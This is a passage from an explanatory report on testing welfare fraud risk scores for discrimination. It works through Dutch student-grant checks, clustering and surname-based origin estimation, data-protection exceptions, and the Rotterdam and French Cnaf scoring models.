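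In 2017, students rated high or very high risk had a lower misuse rate than the others (1.8 per cent against 4.9 per cent), though the difference was not significant. The foundation wrote that the profile seemed unsuitable for this population and that only a new, larger sample could show whether risk profiling of MBO students had any statistical basis.

### What the hit rates of the full process show

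DUO found misuse in 38.9 per cent of the checks in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019, far higher rates than in the random samples. Algorithm Audit therefore called risk profiling effective, in DUO's sense that the process found more misuse than random checks. This is clearly true of the process as a whole. Even if the true misuse rate in 2014 was 6 per cent, the upper end of the interval, the checks found misuse more than six times as often as random ones would have.

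The hit rate fell between 2014 and 2019 because the total includes checks with no known outcome, whose share rose from 12 per cent (375 of 3,179) to 21 per cent (198 of 934). Without those checks, the hit rate was 44 per cent in 2014 and 45 per cent in 2019, so the fall is not a sign that selection got worse.

These figures reflect both the score and the caseworkers' selection. Based on the 2014 sample, random checks among students rated high or very high would have found misuse roughly 14 per cent of the time, with an interval from 6 to 27 per cent. The score therefore seems to have raised the hit rate from about 4 to 14 per cent, and the caseworkers' selection from 14 to 39 per cent.

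In 2019, however, nearly all the students caseworkers picked were in MBO, and in the 2017 sample MBO students with a high rating had a misuse rate of only 1.8 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as about 6 per cent. Most of the 2019 hit rate must therefore have come from the caseworkers' selection or from the way inspectors and DUO assessed the evidence.

A high hit rate also does not show that each feature improved the score. A score that combined one useful feature with two useless ones would still do better than chance, and the useless ones could still disadvantage a group. To find out whether age or education helped, an auditor would have to calculate the score with and without that feature for the same randomly chosen students and compare how well each version ranked the cases of misuse. The rule distinguished 160 combinations of education, age and known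 distance, and 14 cases are far too few for such a comparison. Whether a feature was legally necessary depends partly on such evidence.

### Why hit rates are a poor way to compare groups

The gap in hit rates by origin, 60 per cent against 17 in 2014, was smaller in 2019. Based on the figures in Algorithm Audit's addendum, DUO recorded misuse that year after 51 per cent of completed checks on students with a non-European migration background and 32 per cent of those on other students. An invented example shows that such gaps can arise even if misuse was no more common in the first group, or if DUO checked that group too much.

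Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 students, and their files contain strong signs of misuse, weak signs or none:

| Signs in the file | Group A: students | Group A: misuse | Group B: students | Group B: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Weak | 50 | 10 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| None | 900 | 9 (1%) | 900 | 27 (3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 49 (4.9%) | 1,000 | 51 (5.1%) |

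If the agency visits everyone with strong or weak signs, it applies the same rule to both groups and makes 100 visits in each. The hit rate is 40 per cent in group A and 24 per cent in group B, although misuse is slightly more common in group B. The rates differ because more of the visited students in group A have strong signs and much of the misuse in group B leaves no signs in the file.

Suppose the agency still visits everyone with signs in group A, but in group B visits only the 10 students with strong signs and 15 of the 90 with weak ones. A student with weak signs is then certain to be visited in group A but has a one in six chance in group B. Yet the hit rate in group B is 9 out of 25, or 36 per cent, which is below group A's 40 per cent. Someone who saw only the hit rates would conclude that the agency had not been too strict with group A.

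### Misuse by origin remains unknown

No published figures show how often students with a non-European migration background misused the grant compared with other students. The hit rates are not enough to determine this, and Algorithm Audit considered the random samples too small.

The 2014 sample was too small to show whether misuse differed by origin. If it had the same mix as the population, it contained about 85 students with this background, and at the average misuse rate about 3 of them would have been cases. The statistics office also rounds to the nearest ten, which would have made a breakdown of 14 cases by origin uninformative. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, from 3 to 6 per cent, DUO would have needed a random sample of about 1,600 recipients, half the number that caseworkers picked that year. The random checks that DUO introduced in 2023 could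 eventually supply the data, if someone links their results to origin.

Even a large random sample would remove only the effect of how students were selected. If inspectors judged some students more harshly than others, those students would still show a higher rate of misuse in the sample. To detect this bias, people who could not see the students' names or origin would have to reassess the inspectors' reports.

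## Testing for bias when nobody's origin is recorded

The figures on origin in the student-grant case exist only because Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's records to its own. Agencies rarely hold such data themselves. Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study at Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Some interviewees found it hard to decide which characteristics to test for, and they often lacked data on the relevant ones. Organisations often test for bias by age and sex because they usually have those on file. An agency in DUO's position could have tested carefully for both without learning anything about bias by migration background.

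Auditors have four ways round the gap:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | The agency's own records and scores | Which kinds of people the score rates high | Whether those people share an origin |
| Guessing origin | Names or addresses, and figures on who has or lives at them | A rough disparity by origin | People whose name or address is untypical of their group |
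| Group counts | A statistics office that can link the records to population data | Selection rates by actual origin | Very small groups, and traits the office does not record |
| Collecting origin data | A legal ground, and people willing to answer | Disparities at any step of the process | People who do not answer |

### Clustering

A clustering program sorts people with similar features into groups that nobody has defined in advance. Holstege and colleagues tested whether such a program could have exposed the problem with the student-grant score without data on origin. They used hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021 as a way to find users whom a recommendation system treats badly.

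The auditor chooses a bias metric, a number for each person that records the treatment in question. Here it was 1 for a student whom the score rated high or very high risk and 0 for anyone else, so the average metric of a cluster is its selection rate. The program then works as follows:

1. It puts all students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters it has not yet tried to split, it picks the one with the highest standard deviation of the metric. For a yes-or-no metric this is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share rated high risk. It is largest when q is one half and zero when everyone in the cluster has the same rating.
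3. It splits that cluster in two with a procedure called k-modes. This starts from two typical profiles and assigns each student to the profile that differs from the student on the fewest features. It then replaces each profile with the most common values among its members, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
4. It keeps the split if both new clusters have a minimum number of students and at least one has an average metric no lower than the old cluster's.
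5. It returns to step 2 until it has no cluster left to try or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The condition on the average in step 4 never rules out a split, because the average of a cluster always lies between the averages of its two parts. Only the minimum size limits the splitting. In step 3, k-modes compares students by their features alone, so the metric determines which cluster the program splits but not how it divides the students in that cluster.

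Holstege and colleagues tried minimum cluster sizes of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students. They kept the size whose clusters differed most from one another relative to the variation within each cluster.

#### Sample splitting and the Bonferroni correction

A program that searches for groups with unusual rates will find some by chance. Holstege and colleagues showed this by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people in which the metric had the same expected value for everyone. The clusters differed substantially when measured on the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared on fresh data.

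The remedy is to split the sample. The program formed the clusters from 80 per cent of the students. The auditors then assigned each of the remaining 42,920 to the cluster with the nearest profile and compared selection rates only among these students.

They tested each cluster against all students outside it, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five uses a 1 per cent level and the overall chance stays just below 5 per cent. The stricter level also makes real differences easier to miss, as the simulations confirmed.

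#### Three clusters

The audit covered the 214,599 recipients in 2014 whose distance to their parents was known. The program returned three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical features | All at university, usually far from their parents, often aged 19 or 20 | Often in HBO, no distinct age pattern | Often in MBO, closer to their parents, often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50 |
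| Rated high or very high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Among the students set aside for testing, all three clusters differed significantly from the rest. Cluster 2 differed by only about two percentage points (18.9 per cent against 20.8), yet the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 2 in a million. With this many students, almost any difference is significant, so the test is little help in judging whether a difference matters.

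The program never used the figures on origin in the last row, which Holstege and colleagues calculated afterwards. All students with the same combination of education, age and distance fall into the same cluster, so the auditors could average the shares Statistics Netherlands had supplied for each combination, weighting each by its number of students.

#### How much of this was a discovery

The program formed its clusters from the same three features that largely determined the score, so it was almost certain to find a cluster with many high ratings. Anyone with the scoring tables can list the 80 combinations that reach 60 points before the correction for registration history, and the clusters are a coarse version of that list. Half of the students in cluster 3 were not rated high risk, and cluster 2 contained more students rated high risk than cluster 3 did (about 23,000 compared with 17,000).

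The tool would have produced a similar result for a harmless rule. Suppose an agency scored people only by how often they had sent in forms late, and lateness had nothing to do with origin. The tool would return a cluster of people who are often late, with a significantly higher selection rate than everyone else. That cluster would result from the scoring rule and would not be evidence of discrimination.

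Holstege and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their simulations. When they used a model's predictions as the metric, the clusters often differed significantly even though the true outcome was equally common in all of them. For auditors who want to discount such differences, they suggest a permutation test, in which the auditor shuffles the true outcomes at random many times and checks whether the real differences between clusters are larger than those after shuffling. This was hardly possible for the student-grant score, because DUO had outcomes only for the 3,179 students it had checked, so the audit used an ordinary test.

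The link with origin came entirely from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues say so, and present the comparison as a validation of the clustering rather than a replacement for a test with origin data. They see clusters as a starting point for experts, who would have to work out which protected groups might be involved. In 2012 an expert looking at cluster 3 would have had to know or suspect that many MBO students living near their parents have a migration background, and someone who already suspected that did not need the clusters.

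The description of a cluster can mislead on its own. Cluster 3 has many students aged 15 to 18, which makes youth look like part of the problem, but the age criterion tended to lower the scores of students with a non-European migration background. Most students with that background were in other clusters. An estimated 14,400 were in cluster 3, 20,900 in cluster 2 and 5,600 in cluster 1.

The 2019 data gave a weaker result. The program found only two clusters among 38,976 students. The first consisted entirely of HBO students over 21, of whom 17 per cent were rated high risk and an estimated 14 per cent had a non-European migration background. In the second, 96 per cent were in MBO, 46 per cent were rated high risk and an estimated 36 per cent had a non-European migration background. The program thus put MBO 1-2 and MBO 3-4 in the same cluster, although the share with a non-European migration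 background was 72 per cent in MBO 1-2 and 39 per cent in MBO 3-4.

Clustering should be more useful when the selection rule can't be read from a table, as with a machine-learning model that has hundreds of features or the caseworkers' manual selection. To test the manual selection, an auditor could use "picked for a visit" as the metric and cluster students by household composition, size of the home and distance to school. A cluster of students living with aunts and grandparents might have prompted questions that the scoring table could not. The clustering software accepts any metric, and Holstege and colleagues have published it for free, with a web version for people who do not program.

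### Guessing origin from names and addresses

American lenders and health insurers often do not know their customers' race. In 2009 Marc Elliott and colleagues described a way to estimate it from surname and address together, which researchers usually call Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The US Census Bureau publishes the share of each racial and ethnic group among the bearers of common surnames, as well as the number of residents from each group in small areas. The method combines the two:

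P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose 20 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 80 per cent to group B. An area is home to 0.4 per cent of all members of A and 0.1 per cent of all members of B. For a person with this surname in this area, multiplying the two shares gives 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0008 for A and 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 for B. The products are equal, so the probability of belonging to A is 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent based on surname alone. An auditor can then count this person as half a member of each group instead of assigning them to one.

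The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among members of the same group. Its accuracy also depends on how distinctive the names are. Many Black Americans have surnames that are common among white Americans, so their estimates rely mostly on the address. The method is more accurate for Hispanic and Asian Americans. Estimates can be misleading for people who take a spouse's name.

#### What wrong guesses do to a disparity

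An auditor can tolerate mislabelling some individuals if the measured disparity between the groups is still accurate, but it often is not. In the invented population of 1,000 students, the rule that flags everyone living near their parents flags 100 of the 200 students in group A and 160 of the 800 in group B, so it flags group A at 2.5 times the rate of group B. Suppose the auditor assigns each student to their most probable group, correctly labels 160 of the A students, and wrongly labels 40 B students as A.

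If the mistakes are unrelated to where students live, the rule flags 88 of the 200 students labelled A and 172 of the 800 labelled B. The ratio of the two flag rates falls to 2.0 because each label includes students from both groups.

Mistakes can also exaggerate the disparity. Suppose the 40 students the auditor missed come from areas with few other A families and mostly moved far away, so the rule flags only 4 of them. It then flags 104 of the 200 students labelled A and 156 of the 800 labelled B, and the ratio rises to 2.7. This is a real risk with a score like DUO's, because a student's address would affect both the guess about origin and the score.

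Some of the organisations in Weerts's interviews had experimented with postcodes as a stand-in for migration background, using public figures from Statistics Netherlands. PwC did something similar for the student grant checks, using the make-up of students' neighbourhoods. Comparing neighbourhoods can understate the disparity between groups. The 2014 selection rates were 28 per cent for students with a non-European migration background and 14 per cent for everyone else, a ratio of 2.0. If those rates applied everywhere, the score would rate 21 per cent of students high risk in a neighbourhood where half have this background and 15.4 per cent in one where a tenth do, a ratio of 1.4.

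Surnames are an imperfect guide to origin in the Netherlands. Many families from Suriname and the Caribbean part of the kingdom have Dutch surnames, while a German or French name may look foreign. Sorting names into Dutch and non-Dutch therefore does not reproduce the categories that the audits of the student-grant score used.

#### The surname study at UWV

UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, made such a split in an internal study of its fraud investigations. The newspaper AD and the television programme EenVandaag disclosed the study on 5 October 2026. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) draws on confidential documents and interviews with about ten current and former employees, who described racism in the enforcement department and said managers played down complaints about it. According to Hart van Nederland's *UWV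 beboet mensen met niet-Nederlandse achternaam vaker en hoger* (2026), employees had raised the alarm because they suspected unequal treatment. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that UWV's board had had the analysis since December.

Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft* quotes AD's figures for two districts. The last column shows them as a ratio, calculated as for the student-grant features.

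| District | Non-Dutch surnames among files | Among fines | Fines per file, compared with Dutch surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randstad Noord (including Amsterdam and Utrecht) | 44% | 74% | 3.6 times |
| Zuid (including Eindhoven and Heerlen) | 36% | 71% | 4.4 times |

In Zuid, people with non-Dutch surnames also paid 98 per cent of the total amount. They received 71 per cent of the fines, so their average fine must have been roughly 20 times that of people with Dutch surnames. A gap that large suggests that a few very large fines make up most of the total, which happens easily when there are few files.

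Hart van Nederland's *Mogelijke discriminatie bij UWV* (2026) reports UWV's objection that the data and the method were "onvoldoende geschikt" (insufficiently suitable) and that nobody could draw conclusions from the analysis yet. The figures do not show whether the cases were alike. If UWV's fines rise with the amount wrongly paid, as DUO's did, a group with larger overpayments would pay larger fines even if staff treated everyone equally. This is probably a more serious weakness than errors in sorting the names, which would have made the gaps smaller if they were random. A better analysis would compare people with similar overpayments and explanations, and would give the number of fines.

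The figures also cover only files that investigators had already opened, so they concern the decision to fine someone and cannot show whether UWV investigated people with non-Dutch surnames too often. To find out, UWV would have to compare the 44 and 36 per cent with the corresponding shares among all benefit recipients in the two districts.

AD also found "country of origin" in a work instruction. UWV said it had officially removed this criterion in 2020, but that careless administration had left it visible, though crossed out, in this one document. The agency's head, Abdeluheb Choho, apologised to anyone who felt discriminated against, without conceding that the fines were biased. He also condemned discriminatory remarks that some employees made among themselves.

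The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, demanded a thorough investigation. UWV said a wider inquiry was already under way and it expected results later in 2026. *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Patijn over racisme bij Uitvoeringsinstituut Werknemersverzekeringen* (Vijlbrief, 2026) answered parliamentary questions about the disclosure on 19 November. By early December, no results from the wider inquiry had become public.

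### Group counts from a statistics office

A statistics office that has records of where people and their parents were born can test for bias without guessing their origin. In the student-grant case, such records produced the ratios of 2.0 for the score and 6.2 for the caseworkers' selection. As Weerts explains, the law governing Statistics Netherlands allows the office, under conditions, to process sensitive data for research.

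Researchers can also apply for access to the office's microdata, records on individuals that include migration background and socio-economic status. Some of the professionals Weerts interviewed saw this as a solution. Others were hesitant, because any collection of sensitive data can leak or be misused. The Selectiviteitsscan ("selectivity scan") of the CPB, the government's economic policy analysis bureau, is a possible compromise, because an agency can have its algorithm tested through a third party without getting access to the sensitive data.

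Counts can be useful even if the auditor does not know who was turned down. In a hypothetical example from Weerts, a journalist wants to know whether universities select students unfairly for courses with limited places. The journalist knows who started the courses but not who applied. Men make up 60 per cent of the new computer science students and 50 per cent of the school pupils with suitable subjects. Men were therefore 1.5 times as likely as other pupils to end up on the course, since (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 1.5. Selection may have been unfair, or more men may have applied. The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group, and an agency that uses the whole Dutch population instead of its own recipients can get a meaningless result.

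This method has gaps that careful calculation cannot fill. Statistics Netherlands has no individual data on religion or sexual orientation, so an agency cannot use this method to find out whether a score disadvantages Muslims, for example. The agency also has to think of asking for the figures, which DUO did not do in its 2018 review.

### Collecting origin data for the test

An agency could also ask people about their origin, keep the answers away from caseworkers and use them only for testing. But Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, bans processing "special categories" of personal data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

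The special categories do not match the characteristics that discrimination law protects. Age and sex are not special categories, as Holstege and colleagues point out, so agencies can test for bias by age or sex fairly easily. Trade union membership and genetic data are special categories, but the EU's equality directives do not protect them. Ethnic origin, the characteristic at the centre of the student-grant case, is on both lists, so privacy law makes it hard to find out whether people are being disadvantaged in a way that discrimination law forbids.

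#### Exceptions in the GDPR

The most general exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely and for a specific purpose. A student probably cannot freely refuse a request from the agency that pays their grant and can fine them.

Relying on consent can also distort the result. In 2014 caseworkers picked about 2,020 of the 54,700 recipients with a non-European migration background for checks, or 3.7 per cent. Suppose that DUO had asked all recipients about their background afterwards, and that 80 per cent of those never picked had answered but only 40 per cent of those who had been picked, perhaps because they had lost trust in the agency. DUO would have calculated a rate of 1.9 per cent for the group, about half the real rate.

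Another exception covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest. Some legal scholars argue that testing for discrimination is such an interest. But the exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and Weerts found no Dutch law that provides one for discrimination tests in general. Even an organisation that already holds the data for another purpose can take years to establish whether it may use them for a test.

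#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception written for this purpose. Under the original Article 10(5), organisations that develop high-risk AI systems could process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions were demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
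- The developer limits access to the data and their re-use, and does not pass them on.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The developer records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The exception did not cover organisations that only used a system someone else had built, or any AI system outside the high-risk category. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law in force since July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers users of high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models, subject to the safeguards. The European Commission had also proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but the European Parliament and the member states kept the stricter standard.

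The change helps agencies that score people with machine learning, but it probably does nothing for a rule like DUO's. People wrote that rule entirely themselves, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include programs that only carry out such rules. An agency with a rule like this still needs consent, a specific national law or the help of the statistics office to test it against people's actual origin.

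#### Origin data without reliable outcomes

Even an auditor who knows everyone's origin also needs to know who was breaking the rules to compare errors across groups, such as how often innocent members of each group are checked. All 14 professionals in Weerts's study looked at over-representation in the selection, and at errors where they could.

Random checks would supply the missing outcomes, but the interviewees described resistance to them. Inspectors feel that a visit is pointless when they will almost certainly find nothing. Violations can also be so rare that a useful sample would require more checks than the organisation can carry out. Some interviewees wanted guidance on testing for bias in small datasets with many groups, such as files where most nationalities have only a few people.

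Several interviewees also said that they should not be the ones to decide how large a disparity is acceptable, and had the impression that organisations sometimes leave that decision too much to developers. The four-fifths rule, which PwC applied to the student grant checks, sets a numerical threshold, but Weerts points out that it has no legal status in the Netherlands. Even in the United States, failing it does not by itself prove discrimination.

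## What tests of other welfare risk scores found

The student-grant score was a small rule with a public table, and Statistics Netherlands could count whom it affected. Other European agencies have used larger scores and kept more about them secret. Outsiders' findings depended on the material they could obtain: the whole model in Rotterdam, old code and later some internal counts in France, the results of past checks in Sweden, a partly blacked-out report in Britain, and design documents in Denmark.

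### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a machine-learning model that the consultancy Accenture helped build, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to hand in documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

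Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to find out how such systems work. Rotterdam was the only city that handed over a complete model. It refused to release the records of past investigations used to train the model and sent charts of each feature instead. But the code of the web page with the charts contained the actual records, without names or postcodes. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED used these records to test the model.

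The model had 315 features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationship history, language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each applying up to nine tests to a person's data. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and the program combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The combinations of 315 features are too numerous to list, unlike those in DUO's rule, so the journalists had to run the model to find out what it did.

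#### What the model had learned from

Rotterdam trained the model on people it had already investigated. It had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of those picked at random. The model could therefore learn who had attracted suspicion as well as who had broken the rules. The same risk applies to the weights DUO derived from 934 students.

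The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age had the most influence on the score, nearly three times as much as the next feature, and younger people scored higher.

Rotterdam evaluated the model itself and found it only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. If this refers to the hit rate, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 picked at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

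#### Two ways of measuring a disparity

The journalists ran two tests on every feature, and counted a person as high risk if the score was in the top 10 per cent of the training data. In the first, a test of demographic parity, they compared groups in the original data, such as the shares of parents and non-parents who were high risk. In the second, they scored two copies of the data that differed only in one feature. To test sex, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

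| Feature | People as they were | The same people with only this feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.7 times over-represented among high scores | 1.09 times over-represented (one child) |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher; high risk 1.25 times as often |
| Has not met the Dutch-language requirement | High risk almost 2 times as often | High risk more than 1.5 times as often |

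The second test isolates the effect of a feature inside the model, much like the interventions in the causal definition of a proxy. Being a parent had only a small effect. Parents scored high mainly because of other features that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Being a woman raised the score, but other features hid about half of the effect, as age hid part of the disparity in the student-grant score. Comparing only average scores would therefore have underestimated how much the model used sex.

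The journalists also combined features into profiles. When they changed every record to that of a migrant mother, 26 per cent were high risk, more than five times the share when every record described a single Dutch man. This ratio is an upper extreme, because the journalists built the profiles partly from values they already knew would raise the score, and because changing every record produces some implausible people, such as parents of young children who are over 60. The result shows how far the features can add up, but it is little evidence of how often they did.

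#### Language as a stand-in for origin

The model had no feature for ethnic origin or migration background, but it had about 20 for language. These covered which of 265 languages a person spoke, how well they spoke Dutch and whether they had met the welfare language requirement. When all the Dutch-proficiency features were set to poor for everybody, the model rated 2.2 times as many people high risk as when they were all set to good.

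This is strong evidence that the model penalised poor Dutch, and weaker evidence about origin. The data did not include people's origin, and Rotterdam refused to say how many of its welfare recipients had a migration background. An invented example shows why the two ratios can differ. Suppose that 40 per cent of recipients with a migration background speak poor Dutch, that 5 per cent of the others do, and that poor Dutch makes a person 2.2 times as likely to be high risk. If the groups differed in nothing else, the ratio between them would be:

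(0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6) / (0.05 × 2.2 + 0.95) = 1.4

The real ratio could easily be higher, because neighbourhood and the number of flatmates also raised scores. It could also differ a lot between groups. People whose recorded language was Turkish were under-represented among the high scores, as were Dutch speakers, while people with language code 0, which Rotterdam could not explain, were over-represented. WIRED wrote that the model "discriminates based on ethnicity and gender". The tests show this directly for gender, but for ethnicity it is a reasonable inference from language.

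They also cannot show whether the model was wrong more often about some groups, because the city, citing privacy, did not give the journalists the labels recording which people had broken a rule.

#### Rotterdam's reply

The city accepted the findings and said that its own tests had given similar results. It had changed the selection of features four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and had concluded that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migration background, though it added that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy. Its account of the testing is hard to follow, because it also told the journalists that it had never run the script in the code for comparing groups by sex, age, district and relationship status. Lighthouse mentions this again in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

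Outside criticism also played a part. Rotterdam paused the model after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results, according to another WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, dates the end of the model to 2023 and credits the Lighthouse investigation, but by then Rotterdam had not used the model for almost two years. In 2023 the city was working on a replacement and declined to share the details.

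### The French family-benefits score

Cnaf, the family branch of the French social security system, pays benefits to 13.8 million households and calculates a risk score for each of them every month. The score is meant to predict overpayments of at least €600 over at least six months, whether caused by mistake or fraud. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, of which 7 per cent ended in a finding of fraud. These checks made up less than 1 per cent of all Cnaf's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons of data, but 46 per cent of those that staff made in person.

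The model is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than Rotterdam's trees. Each feature has a coefficient. The program adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Raising e to the power of a feature's coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of an overpayment if everything else stays the same. According to Couturier's written parliamentary question to the government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the coefficients ran from −0.81 to +0.89 in the version that the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net analysed in November 2023. A single feature could therefore multiply the odds by between 0.44 and 2.4.

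La Quadrature du Net worked from old code because Cnaf had released its 2010 and 2014 versions but refused to release the one it was using. In the 2014 version, a recent change to being widowed, divorced or separated multiplied the odds by 1.85, and a child over 19 by 1.55. Code like this shows which circumstances raise a score, but not how many people in each group score near the top.

#### What Cnaf's own counts showed

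The counts by group come from a Cnaf study of households that received benefits in 2024, which the agency's statisticians sent to its ethics committee in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net, which had already gone to court over the score, submitted the study to the judges. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* gives the results for the model that Cnaf had used since late 2019. The last column below is the ratio of selection rates, calculated from the shares as for the student-grant score.

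| Households | Share of all recipients | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks | How many times as likely to be checked as everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% | 7.0 |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% | 5.0 |
| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% | 3.4 |
| Couple, both foreign nationals | 4% | 8% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Couple, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% | 0.5 |

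Households consisting only of foreign adults were 12 per cent of recipients and 33 per cent of those checked, so Cnaf checked them 3.6 times as often as everyone else. Because the percentages are rounded, the ratios for small groups are less precise. The true ratio for couples of two foreign nationals could be anywhere between 2.2 and 3.2.

The brief also gives figures for nationals of countries outside the EU, but these conflict with its other figures if they are shares of all recipients. Couples in which neither partner is an EU national would then make up 6.8 per cent of households, while couples of two foreigners of any nationality make up only 4 per cent. The figures are consistent if they are shares of couples and of single-adult households separately. On that reading, non-EU nationals were 10.6 per cent of single adults and 31.8 per cent of the single adults checked, so they were checked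 at 3.9 times the rate of other single adults. For couples with two non-EU partners, the ratio is 5.0.

Because Cnaf counted by nationality and not by migration background, its study cannot show whether the score singled out French citizens of foreign descent.

#### How much the checkers added

French checkers, like DUO's caseworkers, get a list sorted by score and may depart from it, but their choices seem to have added less to the disparity than the caseworkers' did. Single parents made up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores and 49 per cent of checks. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), they also made up 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent, and checkers worked through nearly all of those files. Unlike in the student-grant checks, starting at the top of the list is enough to explain the increase from 43 to 49 per cent.

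Cnaf says that checkers do not follow the list automatically, since 37 per cent of files scoring 0.9 or more had no check in the next twelve months. La Quadrature du Net points out that the chance of a check still rose with the score, from 28 per cent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 per cent for those above 0.9.

#### Single parents and their overpayments

France has a large random sample with results by group, which the Dutch case lacks. Each year Cnaf checks 6,000 randomly chosen files. The ethics committee's working group reported that 31 per cent of single parents' files contained a long overpayment, compared with 18 per cent of all files. If single parents are 16 per cent of recipients, the rate for everyone else is about 15.5 per cent, half that of single parents.

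The score exaggerated a real difference between single parents and others. Single parents had long overpayments twice as often as others, but were 5 times as likely to be checked. They accounted for 27 per cent of long and large overpayments, so a score that picked exactly the files with such an overpayment would select single parents 27 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 49 per cent because Cnaf checks only the small share of files with the highest scores, where groups with more risk factors are concentrated. The working group expected the figure to fall to between 40 and 43 per cent if Cnaf checked the top 5 per cent of files instead of the top 1 per cent.

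An overpayment also does not necessarily mean misconduct. La Quadrature du Net argues that people in precarious situations make more errors because the rules for their benefits are complicated, and that the state should not use complexity it created as a reason to check them more.

The working group recommended repeating the analysis for nationality and disability. Until someone publishes that analysis, nobody outside Cnaf can tell whether the higher rate of checks on foreign nationals matches a higher rate of overpayments, exceeds it, as it does for single parents, or is unrelated to overpayments.

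#### A new model without nationality

Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code the same month. It left out nationality, sex and address from the start, as well as records of earlier checks and of how often people contacted the agency. Other sensitive features, such as children's ages, could stay if the benefit rules explained their link to overpayments.

Cnaf trained the new model on 12,000 files from the random checks of 2022 and 2023, not on files chosen because of suspicion. Of the 12,000 files, 18 per cent, or about 2,160, had a long and large overpayment, compared with 14 cases in the 2014 sample that could have been used to test DUO's rule. Cnaf also fixed the weights for several years, so that the results of checks cannot feed back into them.

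There are two sets of weights, because since 2025 employers' data have filled in the income declarations for two major benefits, which prevents many errors. The first set, with 17 features, covers the period before the change and the second, with 11, the period after it. These are some of the odds ratios in the first set:

- In-work benefit averaging more than €250 a month: 2.7
- Total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month: 1.5
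- A child who is a student: 1.5
- A partner without a job: 1.3
- Income of at least twice the minimum wage: 0.5

The effects multiply, so the odds for a household with the first three are 2.7 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.1 times those of an otherwise identical household with none of them. If the second household's score were 0.05, the first one's would be 0.24.

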